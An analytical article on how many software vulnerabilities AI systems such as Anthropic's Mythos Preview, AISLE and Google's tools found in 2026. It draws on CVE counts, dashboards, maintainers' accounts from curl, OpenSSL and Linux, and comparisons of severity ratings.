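On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source organisations access to the Mythos Preview model to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also uses the model to search open-source projects. At the launch, it said it had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, but it published details of very few.

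About a week later, VulnCheck tried to establish which public records came from this work. It searched the whole CVE catalogue for the word "Anthropic" and read each of the 75 records that contained it. Of these, 35 described flaws in Anthropic's own tools or in products that connect to them. The other 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or people working with them:

| Product | Records | Who receives credit |
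|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 28 | Seven named researchers "using Claude from Anthropic" |
| wolfSSL | 8 | The security firm Calif, with Claude and Anthropic |
| wolfSSL | 1 | Nicholas Carlini from Anthropic |
| NGINX Plus | 1 | Calif, with Claude and Anthropic |
| FreeBSD | 1 | Nicholas Carlini, using Claude |
| OpenSSL | 1 | Two AISLE researchers and one from Anthropic |

(VulnCheck's summary attributes ten of the records to Calif, but its own list shows nine.)

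Of the 40, VulnCheck could tie only the FreeBSD flaw to Glasswing. Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found and exploited this flaw autonomously. The record's credit mentions neither Glasswing nor Mythos, so the link came from Anthropic's announcement.

A careless count of the search results would give 75, a count of credits gives 40, and a count of confirmed Glasswing discoveries gives one. The last figure was a minimum, as the wolfSSL flaw shows, and most of Glasswing's findings were still secret because maintainers had not fixed them.

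Of the 40 credits, 38 name Claude, but they don't show how much of the work it did. Calif describes its program in *MAD Bugs* (2026) as pairing top models with human expertise, so its nine records are best classed as AI-assisted. The Firefox credits name seven people and one model but don't show what each contributed.

VulnCheck later widened its search to GitHub advisories, changes to the Linux source code and Anthropic's own list of findings, and checked advisories by hand. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports 442 CVE records attributable to Anthropic as of November 9, about 0.5% of the 93,450 records published in 2026 up to then. The rise from 40 to 442 reflects both new discoveries and the wider search, so it can't be read as a growth rate.

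### The half-year count and known exploitation

VulnCheck's half-year report covers more than one AI company. It combines Patrick Garrity's list of Anthropic-credited records with data from the Berkeley Vulnerability Research Initiative, which tracks vulnerabilities found with AI assistance. Garrity is the VulnCheck researcher who carried out the April search. Together, the two datasets contained 1,061 vulnerabilities. VulnCheck does not give the size of each dataset, the overlap between them or how much AI help a flaw needed to be included.

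The total therefore mixes autonomous discoveries with ones that people steered. One flaw that fits the "AI-assisted" label was in Apache ActiveMQ, a program that passes messages between other programs. Naveen Sunkavally of the security company Horizon3.ai gave Claude a few basic prompts and a test system for checking its findings. *The First CVE Wave* (Garrity, 2026) quotes him describing the result as "80% Claude with 20% gift-wrapping by a human".

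VulnCheck then compared the 1,061 vulnerabilities with its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used and found 14 matches, or 1.3%. Attackers had tried four of the 14 on VulnCheck's canaries, vulnerable computers it puts online to detect attacks. The affected products included Microsoft Windows, the Linux kernel, ActiveMQ and the publishing software Ghost.

VulnCheck put the half-year's exploitation rate across all software at 1.4%. At that rate, about 15 of 1,061 flaws would be exploited, which is almost exactly what it found. Garrity concluded that AI lets people find more vulnerabilities, but that these are no more likely than others to attract attackers.

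The two percentages measure slightly different things, however. The 1.3% is the share of flaws in one set that attackers have exploited. To get the 1.4%, VulnCheck divided the 495 flaws it added to its catalogue by the number of CVE records published in the same six months, which must have been about 35,000. But 148 of the 495 had been public for more than a year before evidence of exploitation appeared, so they were not among the new records. That leaves at most 347 of the roughly 35,000 new records, or about 1%, that were known to have been exploited.

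The rate for AI-assisted discoveries may thus have been a little above the rate for comparable new flaws, but the difference is too small to mean much. At a rate of 1%, about 11 of 1,061 flaws would be exploited, and 14 could easily be due to chance. The AI datasets may also include older records, which attackers have had longer to exploit.

The 1.3% is provisional because many flaws published in May and June had not yet had time to appear in VulnCheck's catalogue. The median time from publication to inclusion was 80 days. The 1,061 also include only flaws whose finders accepted public credit, usually after reporting them to the software's maker. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to do either, so the figure doesn't measure how often attackers use AI to find vulnerabilities.

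By November, attackers had exploited two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic (0.45%). Two cases are too few to show that the flaws Anthropic finds are less likely to be exploited than those found by others.

### Anthropic's dashboard, step by step

Searches like VulnCheck's start with published records and work backwards. A dashboard maintained by Anthropic (2026) starts with everything its models suspected and follows the findings towards publication. It covers flaws in open-source software found by Mythos Preview and other Claude models. These are the figures for November 2, 2026, with definitions from the dashboard and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026):

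| Stage | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Each distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced |
| Reviewed | 6,376 | Candidates that outside security firms examined |
| Confirmed valid | 6,009 | Reviewed findings that the firms judged to be real |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | Confirmed findings sent to maintainers |
| Reported directly | 3,225 | Findings sent without the same outside review |
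| Total reported | 5,087 | Both kinds of report, across 680 projects |
| Acknowledged | 3,635 | Reports to which a maintainer responded |
| Patched | 629 | Reported flaws for which maintainers released a fix |
| CVE records | 230 | CVE numbers assigned to findings |
| GitHub advisories | 503 | GitHub advisory numbers assigned to findings |

#### From candidates to confirmed findings

The first figure counts only problems the models suspected. Outside firms have examined 17% of them. The firms try to reproduce each flaw, assess its severity and write a report if they believe it is real. Anthropic calls this human review the "rate limiting step".

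The firms agreed with Claude that the bug was real in 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. This is a looser test than acceptance by the recipient, because it counts duplicates and flaws that a maintainer does not intend to fix. On HackerOne, many such reports would end up as "duplicate" or "informative".

The 94.2% figure comes from reviewed findings, which are not a random sample because Anthropic prioritises those that look severe. The remaining candidates could contain a larger share of mistakes, harmless bugs or repeated discoveries of the same flaw, so multiplying 37,966 by 94.2% does not show that Claude has found about 35,800 vulnerabilities.

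#### From confirmation to reports

After outside review, 1,862 findings reached maintainers, less than a third of those confirmed. Anthropic says many real bugs are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them, though some of the unreported findings will be duplicates.

The larger group of 3,225 reports did not go through that review, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unfiltered findings. Anthropic warns that this group may contain false positives. The total of 5,087 therefore counts the reports that maintainers received. Adding the 6,009 confirmed findings to it would count many flaws twice.

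These totals can also fall. Three of them, including the number of reports, were lower in November than in October because Anthropic had found that many reported findings were duplicates and stopped counting them. A difference between two dates may therefore reflect the removal of duplicates rather than a change in what the models found.

#### From reports to fixes and public notices

An acknowledgement shows only that a maintainer replied, possibly to reject the finding. The 629 patches are better evidence that maintainers considered the flaws worth fixing. They amount to 12% of the reports. Maintainers need time to prepare fixes, and some repair a flaw without telling Anthropic, so the other 88% are not all failures. The dashboard doesn't show whether users have installed the patches.

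The number of patches has grown faster than critics suggest. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) quoted 421 from the dashboard in early September, and the total rose by 208 to 629 in about two months. VulnCheck reported only 15 new fixes over the same period, for a total of 217, based on the status labels in a separate list. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the dashboard total is higher because it includes fixes by maintainers who never replied to the report.

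The 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories add up to 733 identifiers, more than the number of patched findings. The total can be higher because one finding can have both kinds of identifier, and some findings receive one before a fix is ready. It therefore doesn't measure the number of distinct vulnerabilities or fixes. The 230 CVE records show how much of Anthropic's work has entered the CVE catalogue.

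VulnCheck's count of 442 is higher because it includes work outside this program. The dashboard names none of the 28 Firefox CVE records on VulnCheck's April list.

The dashboard has a larger gap. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco use Mythos Preview on their own products, and Cornelißen points out that the bugs they find and quietly fix don't appear on the dashboard. Anthropic reported that by late May, it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they considered high or critical. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them in those two categories. Outsiders can't check these totals against public records.

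### Firefox 150 and its three credits

The number of credits can be far lower than the number of flaws fixed. In Firefox 150, released in April 2026, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities it had found while testing Mythos Preview. Sonatype counted 40 CVE records for the release, although its breakdown by severity adds up to 43. Only three of the records credited Anthropic.

Each of the three numbers is useful for a different purpose. The 271 measures the repair work that followed Mozilla's test of the model. The 40 is the number of separate entries a company would find in the CVE catalogue, including any for flaws other people reported. The three credits measure how often the public record named Anthropic. A researcher who counted only the credits would have found about 1% of the fixes.

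The same method had worked much better two months earlier, when Firefox 148 had 22 records crediting Anthropic's researchers, each for a separate flaw. Between the two releases, the number of AI-found flaws rose about twelvefold, but the number of credited records fell to three.

The most likely explanation is that the work moved inside Mozilla. For Firefox 148, Anthropic's researchers reported flaws to Mozilla as outsiders, so they received individual credit. For Firefox 150, Mozilla ran the model on its own code, so it could group the results in collective records and had little reason to credit an outside finder. As more software makers run AI systems themselves, credits could become a less reliable measure of AI use even as that use increases.

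### Credits to Google, AISLE, OpenAI and XBOW

Google's Chrome browser shows the same problem on a larger scale. In 2025 the Chrome security team worked with Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, on an AI agent called Big Sleep. It found flaws in Chrome's graphics software and JavaScript engine, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). In early 2026 the Chrome team built another system, based on Google's Gemini models, to search much more of the browser's code. One flaw it found had been in the code for more than 13 years and could have helped an attacker read files on a user's computer.

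Chrome versions 149 and 150 fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 versions combined. SecurityWeek reported that by the end of July, Google had fixed over 1,800 bugs in 2026 and had confirmed that AI caused the increase. Yet Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), the release notes for version 151, lists a critical flaw only as "Reported by Google", so readers can't tell whether Big Sleep, the newer system or an employee working by hand found it.

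Sonatype's April count shows how strict rules affect the totals for other companies. It included a record only if the software's maker, the CVE record or an authoritative post explicitly attributed the discovery to AI. The right-hand column lists larger claims that did not meet this test:

| Finder | Public records with AI attribution, January to April 2026 | Larger claim |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 31 | Thousands of vulnerabilities |
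| AISLE | about 26 | More than 180 CVE numbers |
| XBOW | 3 | About 1,060 bounty submissions |
| Others, including OpenAI | about 2 | 10 CVE numbers, claimed by OpenAI |

Sonatype's count is incomplete even by its own standard. Its list contains no wolfSSL or NGINX records, although VulnCheck had found ten such records that credited Anthropic, nine of which named Claude.

AISLE is best known for its work on OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. It found all 12 of the vulnerabilities that OpenSSL's maintainers announced in January 2026. In *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days* (2026), the company writes that people choose the targets, supervise the system, and check fixes and reports for prominent projects, but "don't perform the vulnerability discovery". If this account is accurate, the system found the flaws autonomously.

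By about June, AISLE listed 231 CVE numbers in 57 projects, including 94 for high or critical flaws. These are the company's own figures, but each CVE number refers to a public record, so outsiders can check that the flaw exists. It is harder to check that an AI system found it. For example, the OpenSSL record that AISLE shares with Anthropic lists people and their employers but no AI tool.

XBOW's three records are for flaws in Microsoft's online services, including the Bing search engine. Many of XBOW's bounty submissions were about companies' own websites, where flaws rarely receive a CVE number. The count also excludes XBOW's 2025 work on open-source software.

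Some finders publish the number of accepted fixes instead of CVE records. The security company Trail of Bits lists 2,036 potential bugs reported to open-source projects, 1,357 of which it marks as confirmed. Maintainers had merged fixes for 466. A merged fix is good evidence of a real bug, but it doesn't establish that the bug was a vulnerability.

### The rise in severe CVE records

Many vulnerabilities found by AI are not credited to it, so another approach is to look for a change in the total number of vulnerabilities, credited or not. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, counted high- and critical-severity CVE records from 21 large software makers and projects, including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Linux and Mozilla. It chose well-known organisations to exclude poor-quality records from less reliable sources.

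Before the Mythos announcement in April, the 21 organisations had never published more than about 490 severe vulnerability records in a month. They published about 1,550 in June and about 2,500 in July, roughly five times the earlier high.

Epoch AI first reported that June's count was more than 3.5 times the previous record, then put at about 440. Organisations later revised severity scores and older records, which raised the previous record to 490 and lowered the ratio to about 3.2. The increase is not in doubt, but recent monthly figures may change again.

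The timing is consistent with AI having an effect, and some organisations have confirmed that it did. Google attributes the surge in Chrome fixes to its AI systems. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, reports that Project Zero now finds several vulnerabilities a week in targets where it used to find a few a year. This is stronger evidence than an industry-wide total because it compares the same team's results on the same software.

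The growth also extends well beyond a few companies that run AI programs. By May, the number of CVE records assigned by GitHub, mostly for open-source projects, was up 476% on the year before. GitHub told Garrity that no single reporter accounted for more than about 3% of the volume and no project for more than about 7%. Widespread access to better AI models would explain this pattern, but so would more people looking for flaws.

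Epoch AI warns that interest in finding bugs has grown along with the tools. CVE submissions had been growing for years, and Sonatype reports that they rose by another third in the year to the first quarter of 2026, before the Mythos announcement. Changes in how organisations number flaws can also affect the total. In an earlier example from VulnCheck, several security companies began assigning many more CVE numbers to flaws in WordPress add-ons.

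The increase in published vulnerabilities since AI tools became common can overstate or understate AI's contribution. Suppose a software maker published 100 records of severe vulnerabilities per month before then and now publishes 500. If 150 of the 400 additional records come from extra staff and a new policy of numbering bugs that the company used to fix quietly, AI accounts for at most 250 of the increase. But if the people who found the original 100 by hand now use AI, it also contributes to many discoveries that the increase doesn't include.

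Credits to AI don't account for the whole increase. The July total exceeded the previous monthly high by about 2,000 severe records in 21 organisations alone, while VulnCheck could attribute only 442 records of any severity to Anthropic over more than ten months. Some of the remaining increase must come from AI use that nobody credited, as at Google, and some from other causes. Nobody can calculate the shares from public records.

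## What software maintainers found when they checked AI reports

Public records leave out the reports that maintainers rejected, but some maintainers have described them. Maintainers' accounts of AI reports can seem contradictory. On January 26, 2026, the lead developer of the file-transfer tool curl explained that he was ending its paid bounty, partly because of false AI-written reports. The next day, the encryption project OpenSSL announced the 12 vulnerabilities that AISLE's system had found.

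### curl

#### False reports and the end of the bounty

curl opened its bounty program on HackerOne in April 2019. Researchers earned over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, and the Internet Bug Bounty supplied the money. In the earlier years more than 15% of reports described a real vulnerability. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, lead developer Daniel Stenberg wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026).

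Stenberg calls worthless AI-written reports "slop" and complained about them in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). The slides for a later talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), examine one example, which attributed the vulnerability to a function that does not exist and offered a made-up crash and debugging session as proof. Seth Larson, who triages reports for open-source projects, explained in ITPro's *AI 'slop security reports' are driving open source maintainers mad* that such reports look plausible at first, so maintainers have to spend time refuting them.

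Stenberg thought the reports people wrote themselves had become worse too, and that many reporters exaggerated a flaw's importance but rarely helped to fix it. He stopped the payments at the end of January to remove the incentive for bad reports, and moved reporting from HackerOne to GitHub.

#### Better reports, and more of them

Even then, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to an interview quoted in Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. Scans of curl's code by several AI tools, mainly from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI, also led to 200 to 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more CVE records between about mid-2025 and May 2026.

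curl returned to HackerOne in March 2026, still without paying for reports. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15–16% of them described real vulnerabilities. For every 100 reports in 2025, with fewer than five real vulnerabilities among them, curl was now receiving 200 with about 31. It was therefore confirming vulnerabilities at least six times as fast.

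Ending the payments may have discouraged careless reporters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because maintainers of the Linux kernel and many other projects noticed a similar improvement at about the same time.

#### The Mythos scan

Anthropic offered the curl project access to its Mythos model through the Linux Foundation, but the project never received it. Someone else used the model to scan curl's code and sent Stenberg a report on May 6. The report covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities.

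curl's security team checked the five for several hours and accepted one, as a low-severity vulnerability. Another was an ordinary bug. The other three were false positives, which described limitations that curl's documentation already mentions. The scan also described about 20 bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found hardly any mistakes among those.

In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing. He saw no evidence that it was much better at finding flaws than earlier AI tools, though he considered all of these tools far better than traditional code analysers. He acknowledged that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find and that Mythos might do better on other software. The test was also limited because it was a single scan that somebody else set up.

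In September, Anthropic employee Luna Tong found a more serious flaw in curl, a memory error, using the company's OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects. The flaw could have let a malicious server run code on a computer that was uploading data to it, though Stenberg thought a crash much more likely. It was the third curl vulnerability since 2021 to be rated "high", and the curl project released its next version early to fix it. The May scan had reported no memory errors of this kind, so it missed this one if the faulty code was already there.

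In November the same service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg published the team's initial verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

| curl's verdict | Mythos scan, May | OSS Scanner, November |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 (20%) | 5 (11%) |
| Ordinary bug | 1 (20%) | 36 (80%) |
| Not a bug | 3 (60%) | 4 (9%) |
| Total claimed | 5 | 45 |

In November, 41 of the 45 findings described a real defect, but all five vulnerabilities were low severity. One of the wrong findings proposed a fix that would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg rated the reports as high quality but said they were "way too eager" to call a bug a vulnerability. He was considering leaving the program if the findings stayed so trivial.

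#### Too many good reports

By autumn, Stenberg complained mainly about the workload. He wrote that all of the hundreds of vulnerability reports from recent months had involved AI, and that slop had practically disappeared. Well-founded reports take longer to assess than obviously false ones, and he estimated that each takes between hours and days.

curl therefore stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole of July 2026. Stenberg's blog describes the break as possibly the project's best decision in a long while, and no emergency occurred during it. Since October 26, curl has also asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, so that others can help assess and repair them. Stenberg accepts that this gives attackers a little more time to use them.

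In April he had expected close to 50 published vulnerabilities in 2026. By November the team had confirmed 81.

### OpenSSL and AISLE

OpenSSL's advisories name the people who reported each flaw and the people who wrote the fix, and the April one also gives the date of every report. They therefore allow a check on AISLE's account in Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months*, written by one of the company's founders. (A zero-day here is a flaw the maintainers did not know about.)

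| OpenSSL release | Vulnerabilities announced | Credited to AISLE | Fixed with AISLE's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| January 2026 | 12 | 12 | 5 |
| April 2026 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 23 | 20 | 10 |

The ten fixes are better evidence of useful work than the 20 credits. OpenSSL's maintainers must maintain any code they accept, and reporters often leave them to write the fix. Fort writes that AISLE's system generated these fixes and that the maintainers changed them little or not at all. Review by AISLE's own staff "only rarely changes anything", according to *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*. Fort reports that OpenSSL's maintainers also use AISLE's system to examine proposed code changes before release.

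The table counts only accepted findings, so it doesn't give an acceptance rate to compare with curl's. It also includes flaws that others reported first. The April advisory from OpenSSL (2026) lists six reports of one flaw, and AISLE's came last, 45 days after the first. AISLE was the third of four to report another flaw. A bounty platform would normally have closed both of AISLE's reports as duplicates. In January, AISLE also shared credit for at least one flaw with an outside researcher, according to OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6*.

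#### The flaw that AISLE and Anthropic both found

On January 6, Stanislav Fort and Pavel Kohout of AISLE reported another of the flaws in the April release and wrote the fix. Alex Gaynor of Anthropic reported the same flaw 63 days later, on March 10, about four weeks before OpenSSL announced it. The flaw made a program read up to 15 bytes beyond the end of its data, which could crash it under unusual conditions.

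Fort is guessing that Gaynor used Mythos. He says the episode supports his view that a specialised system matters more than the underlying model, but concedes that one shared discovery cannot settle the question. The dates are weak evidence for that view because AISLE had been searching OpenSSL since August 2025, and a team that starts earlier will often report earlier. The episode is better evidence that separate teams now find the same flaws within weeks of each other, so an attacker could find them too.

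### The Linux kernel

The Linux kernel's security team went through a similar change, though it had no bounty program to close. In 2025 Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, counted about one hallucinated AI report a week, according to LWN's *Quote of the week* (2025). In *Linux Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman Says AI Tools Now Useful, Finding Real Bugs* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026), he said these reports had not worried the team much, because the kernel has many maintainers to share the work.

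Willy Tarreau, who also handles kernel security reports, wrote in a comment reproduced by Willison that the kernel security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and perhaps ten a week in 2025. The whole increase was AI slop. By early 2026, the list was receiving five to ten reports a day. Most were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. Almost every day, two different people reported the same bug, which Tarreau had never seen before.

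In May, Linux creator Linus Torvalds called the Linux security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because so many people were finding the same bugs with the same tools. He said maintainers spent their time forwarding reports or replying that the bug had already been fixed, as quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. Under the kernel's new rules, people should openly report bugs they find with AI to the maintainers of the affected code and include a tested demonstration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. Torvalds reasoned that a bug one person can find with AI is hardly a secret.

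The new documentation, as quoted by Slashdot, also says that most bugs sent to the security team are ordinary bugs that reporters wrongly classed as security problems. This is compatible with Tarreau's account if by "correct" he means that the bug exists. Stenberg found the same pattern in Anthropic's 45 reports.

Many of the bugs still received CVE numbers. TechSpot (2026) reports that each Linux kernel release used to fix about 500 flaws with CVE numbers, and that the figure was approaching 2,000 by late summer 2026. Most of the flaws were lower priority, often in old or obscure drivers, according to Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026).

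### Why the accounts differ

AI tools produce very different reports depending on who runs them. In a comment quoted by AISLE, Fort argues that mass adoption made the typical report worse while making the best ones better. curl's experience fits this. The project closed its bounty because of bad reports, yet AISLE's staff have found 35 published vulnerabilities in its code, more than any other group or person. AISLE's staff also have specialised tools, so their skill does not explain the whole difference. Stenberg advises everyone else to start a report with a short explanation written by a person, before the hundreds of lines that the AI produced.

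Checking findings before sending them can also remove most of the maintainers' work. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a GitHub and Microsoft pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Even if the raw findings numbered only 2,000, each project would have received over 300 on average without the checks, instead of about 16. But maintainers still have work to do when a check only confirms that a bug exists. Anthropic sent curl its 45 findings with demonstrations that reproduced the problems, and the curl team still had to work out which ones mattered for security.

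A tool will also find fewer flaws if maintainers have already fixed those found by earlier tools. Suppose a project has 100 flaws that AI can find, and three equally good tools are used in turn, each finding 60% of those that remain. If the maintainers fix everything in between, the first tool finds 60, the second 24 and the third about ten. Mythos examined curl after several other tools had, which helps explain why its list of flaws was short. Curl may still have had many flaws in May, since its October release alone fixed 22 vulnerabilities, though some of those may have been in newer code.

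Latecomers also report more flaws that maintainers already know about. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity noted that maintainers appeared to have fixed several of the flaws on Anthropic's public list before Anthropic reported them.

The recipient's definition of a security flaw can change the result even when everyone agrees on the facts. According to *Linus Does Not Want Your AI Vibes in security@kernel.org* (2026), the kernel's documentation excludes problems in unsupported versions, problems in test features meant for developers, and attacks that already require administrator rights. curl has been raising its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, so its 11% for November is not strictly comparable with the 15–16% from spring. OpenSSL gave a low severity rating to the flaw that AISLE and Anthropic both found, while the US vulnerability database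 scored it 9.1 out of 10, or critical.

This also helps explain why maintainers' figures differ from those of AI companies. Anthropic's 94.2% figure is based on a looser test, which is only whether a bug is real. By that test, 91% of the November findings at curl would pass, but curl accepted only 11% as vulnerabilities.

### How typical these maintainers are

curl was not a typical project in 2025. Figures that HackerOne gave Stenberg show that the number of reports to curl rose sharply over a year, while other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails, received about as many as before or slightly fewer. A reader who knew only Stenberg's posts would have overestimated how much slop those projects were getting. He could not explain the difference.

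The 2026 improvement seems to be much more widespread. When Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon whether others saw more and better reports, people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python, Wireshark and Ruby, said they did. He called the poll unscientific, and maintainers who had seen no change had little reason to answer. William Woodruff, another open-source developer, wrote in a comment quoted by Valsorda that he triages well over a dozen reports a week, and that many describe a real defect whose effect on a typical user is unclear.

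*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey that asked 234 open-source contributors and maintainers about proposed code changes. Respondents estimated that about a quarter of these changes were low-quality or AI-generated, rising to close to a third in projects with more than 50 contributors. Those figures can't be applied to vulnerability reports. Stenberg wrote in January that curl had no such trouble with code changes, while false vulnerability reports were overwhelming the project.

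The maintainers who write publicly also tend to work on famous software, which attracts both the best AI teams and the most careless beginners. Small projects may receive few reports of either kind, or have nobody with time to check them. Larson points out that security reports are sensitive, which discourages maintainers from discussing them. Even within the kernel's security team, accounts of 2025 differ. Kroah-Hartman counted about one false AI report a week, while Tarreau's figures imply around seven. The shift from false reports to real but often minor bugs is fairly certain because maintainers of so many projects describe it, but a percentage from curl should not be applied to other software.

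## Severity, type of flaw and choice of target

Maintainers and AI companies may agree that a bug exists but disagree about how serious it is. In September 2026 Garrity measured this gap using Anthropic's ledger, the public list of findings behind its dashboard. Among findings rated for severity by both Claude and the maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

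### How a real flaw can get an inflated score

Of every 200 such findings, Claude put 183 in the top two severity categories, and the maintainers put about 103 there. The other 80 or so weren't necessarily false alarms, because a severity score depends on assumptions about how people use the software.

A model and a maintainer can agree about a mistake in the code but rate its severity differently. Suppose a program misbehaves when it opens a damaged file. A model that has studied only the faulty code may assume that an attacker could send the file over a network and take over the program without any action by a user. Under CVSS version 3.1, those assumptions give a score of 9.8, which is critical. The maintainer may know that the code only handles files people open on their own computers and that the worst result is a crash, which gives a score of 5.5, or medium.

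Anthropic similarly explains that Claude rates a finding before the maintainer has commented, and that many projects have their own severity rules. Garrity suspects that Claude was also working from generic instructions instead of ones written by a severity specialist. He could not test this because the ledger leaves out the individual CVSS choices behind each rating. Cornelißen, who runs a smaller AI search of open-source projects, says that ratings are seldom right when nine in ten findings are marked high or critical. He also notes that Anthropic has acknowledged complaints from some maintainers about inflated ratings.

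The outside security firms that review findings for Anthropic agree with Claude much more often. By November the dashboard compared their ratings for 1,868 findings:

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 302 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 1,128 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 404 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 34 |

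Claude's severity ratings matched the firms' in 88.0% of cases. Claude rated 76.6% of these findings high or critical, and the firms 75.5%. They disagreed mainly over the critical category, where the firms accepted only 170 of Claude's 302 ratings. When the ratings differed, Claude's was higher in 169 of 225 cases.

Anthropic writes that the firms tend to give lower ratings because they consider each project's circumstances. This tendency barely changed the share of findings rated high or critical, so it explains little of the 40-point gap with maintainers. The two comparisons also cover different findings, as Claude's own figures of 91.5% and 76.6% show. If the firms saw Claude's ratings first, that could have increased the agreement. A better test would have Claude, a firm and the maintainer rate the same findings independently.

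Maintainers have a stake in the severity rating too. A high rating can force them to release a fix early, as it did at curl in September, so they have some reason to prefer a lower one.

Even by the maintainers' ratings, 51.3% of the findings were serious, compared with a third of XBOW's reports on HackerOne. But Anthropic prioritises findings that look severe, so Claude's typical finding is probably less serious than these.

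### Flaws that a machine can confirm

In 2025 Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop that the flaws AI systems find vary widely in impact but are all relatively easy to test for and confirm with software. He thought this was mostly because language models work well with firm instructions and clear feedback.

When a test gives clear feedback, an agent can try an input, observe the result and adjust its next attempt. After the search, the same test filters out most of the agent's mistakes before a person has to read them.

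Cross-site scripting has such a test, as XBOW's validators showed, and so do memory errors in C. A C program can read or write outside the memory reserved for a piece of data, often with no visible effect. Developers can build a version of the program that stops when this happens and reports the line of code responsible. Many titles in Anthropic's ledger similarly give a type of memory error, followed by a file name and line number.

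Memory errors also make up most of the published results. Anthropic's dashboard lists 95 public CVE records and the type of each flaw. In 65 of them (68%), the program reads or writes outside the bounds of a block of memory or uses memory it has already released. Only one record is for cross-site scripting, which made up about half of XBOW's findings on Docker Hub. The choice of target probably explains most of that difference, since XBOW attacked web applications and much of the software on Anthropic's list is written in C or C++.

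Verma (2026), in *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category*, found a similar pattern in a wider set of discoveries. Verma's employer, the security company Securin, compared about 186 CVE records attributed to AI with all 40,323 records in its 2026 data. The article gives two slightly different sets of shares, but both show the same contrast:

| Type of weakness | AI-discovered | All 2026 records |
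|---|---|---|
| Memory corruption | 50.1% or 57.7% | 18.4% or 19.0% |
| Injection, including cross-site scripting | 4.2% or 3.8% | 23.0% or 20.1% |

CVE records leave out most flaws in companies' own websites, where XBOW did much of its work, so the low share of injection flaws doesn't mean AI systems are bad at finding them.

### Google's comparison of AI-discovered and other flaws

In 2025, Michiel Prins of HackerOne told CyberScoop that AI tools like XBOW excelled in volume but not yet in "business impact". In HackerOne's announcement of its new leaderboards, he credited individual researchers with most of the high-impact discoveries.

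Newer evidence suggests that AI-discovered flaws are, on average, more serious than others. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) appeared on September 30. The group examined vulnerabilities disclosed from January 2025 to August 2026, including roughly 60,000 from the first eight months of 2026. It labelled some of them "likely AI-discovered" and compared these with the rest. The main results come from Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, and the high-risk shares from Antipov (2026), in *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей*:

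| | Likely AI-discovered | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Allows remote code execution | 50% | 26% |
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| High risk | 4% | 3% |

Remote code execution means an attacker can run commands on someone else's computer over a network. Google uses its own risk ratings, which don't correspond to CVSS scores, so its 4% high-risk share can't be compared directly with the ratings in Anthropic's ledger.

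The difference in remote code execution is too large to dismiss as chance. Even if Google had labelled only 100 flaws as AI-discovered, a share of 50% would be very unlikely if the true rate were 26%. In a group of that size, however, the difference between 4% and 3% would be a single flaw. The study therefore shows a clear shift from low to medium risk but almost no difference at the highest risk level.

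#### Why the groups differ

Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that Google's researchers thought the result largely reflected how people use the systems. Research teams point AI agents at infrastructure and at the boundaries between ordinary and privileged users. Antipov's examples are C and C++ libraries and hypervisors, the programs that run virtual computers.

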